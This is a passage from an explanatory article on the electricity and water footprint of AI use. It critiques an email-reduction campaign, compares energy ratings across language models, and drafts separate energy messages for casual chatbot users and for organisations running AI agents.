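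The Environment Agency told ISPreview that data centre developers should consider water when they choose a site and a cooling system, and should look for alternatives to the public supply. Unlike deleting emails, these choices can make a large difference to local water use.

The energy supplier OVO ran a similar campaign in 2019, asking people to send fewer thank-you emails. According to the World Economic Forum's *How your 'thank you' emails are polluting the planet* (2019), Britain would save 16,433 tonnes of carbon a year if every adult sent one fewer email a day. OVO compared this to more than 81,000 flights to Madrid. That is 0.2 tonnes per flight, which can only be one passenger's share. The saving per adult is about 0.3 kg a year, or 0.004% of the 7 tonnes that Ritchie gives as the average Briton's footprint.

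### Energy labels for models

The AI Energy Score ratings differ widely between models. Among the text-generation models that Luccioni and colleagues list, the chips used 18.9 Wh to answer a thousand queries with Google's Gemma 7B and 3,426 Wh with Cohere's Command-R Plus, about 180 times as much. Processing queries in batches would probably narrow this gap.

A label can influence choices, as the British experiment with energy grades found, but the savings depend on who is choosing. A casual user who picks the efficient model saves a few watt-hours a day and may get worse answers. An organisation with many agents could save hundreds of kilowatt-hours a year per heavy user by making the same choice. Labels would therefore be most useful to companies buying AI services and developers choosing default models.

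The existing scheme is limited because it covers closed models only if their companies volunteer, and few have done so. It also rates single requests, while labels for agents would need to give the energy per completed task. Those labels would also need a date, since the IEA reports that the energy used for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year.

### Two rewritten messages

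Campaigns could avoid most of these mistakes by stating what they are counting, what the figure includes, when it was measured and which decision it should inform. Casual users and organisations that run AI agents need separate messages, because their electricity use differs by a factor of hundreds.

For casual users:

A short question to a chatbot and its answer use about 0.3 watt-hours, according to estimates from 2025. This covers the data centre's computers and cooling, but not your own device or the development of the model, which might double the figure. Fifteen questions a day for a year use about 1.6 kilowatt-hours, less than one cycle of a tumble dryer, so you don't need to ask fewer questions to save electricity. It makes more sense to be careful with generating video, since a five-second clip used about 940 watt-hours in a 2025 test, as much as 3,000 short questions. Data centres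 as a whole used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, mostly for other work, and may use 950 in 2030. If that concerns you, you could ask your elected representatives how new data centres will get their power and who will pay for it.

For organisations that run agents:

Employers should track the tokens their AI agents process, because the number of prompts is a poor guide to electricity use. One heavy user's coding agents used an estimated 150 watt-hours per prompt (range 60 to 290) between 31 May and 25 July 2026. This covers electricity used in data centres, including cooling, but not training or office computers. A hundred employees with the same habits would use about 110,000 kilowatt-hours a year (range 40,000 to 220,000), as much as ten average US households. Employers can use their own token logs to decide which model should be the default and when employees should run several agents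 at once. Before renewing a contract, they should ask the supplier how much energy it uses per million new, cached and output tokens, and where its data centres are. They should recalculate their electricity use every year and whenever they change models.
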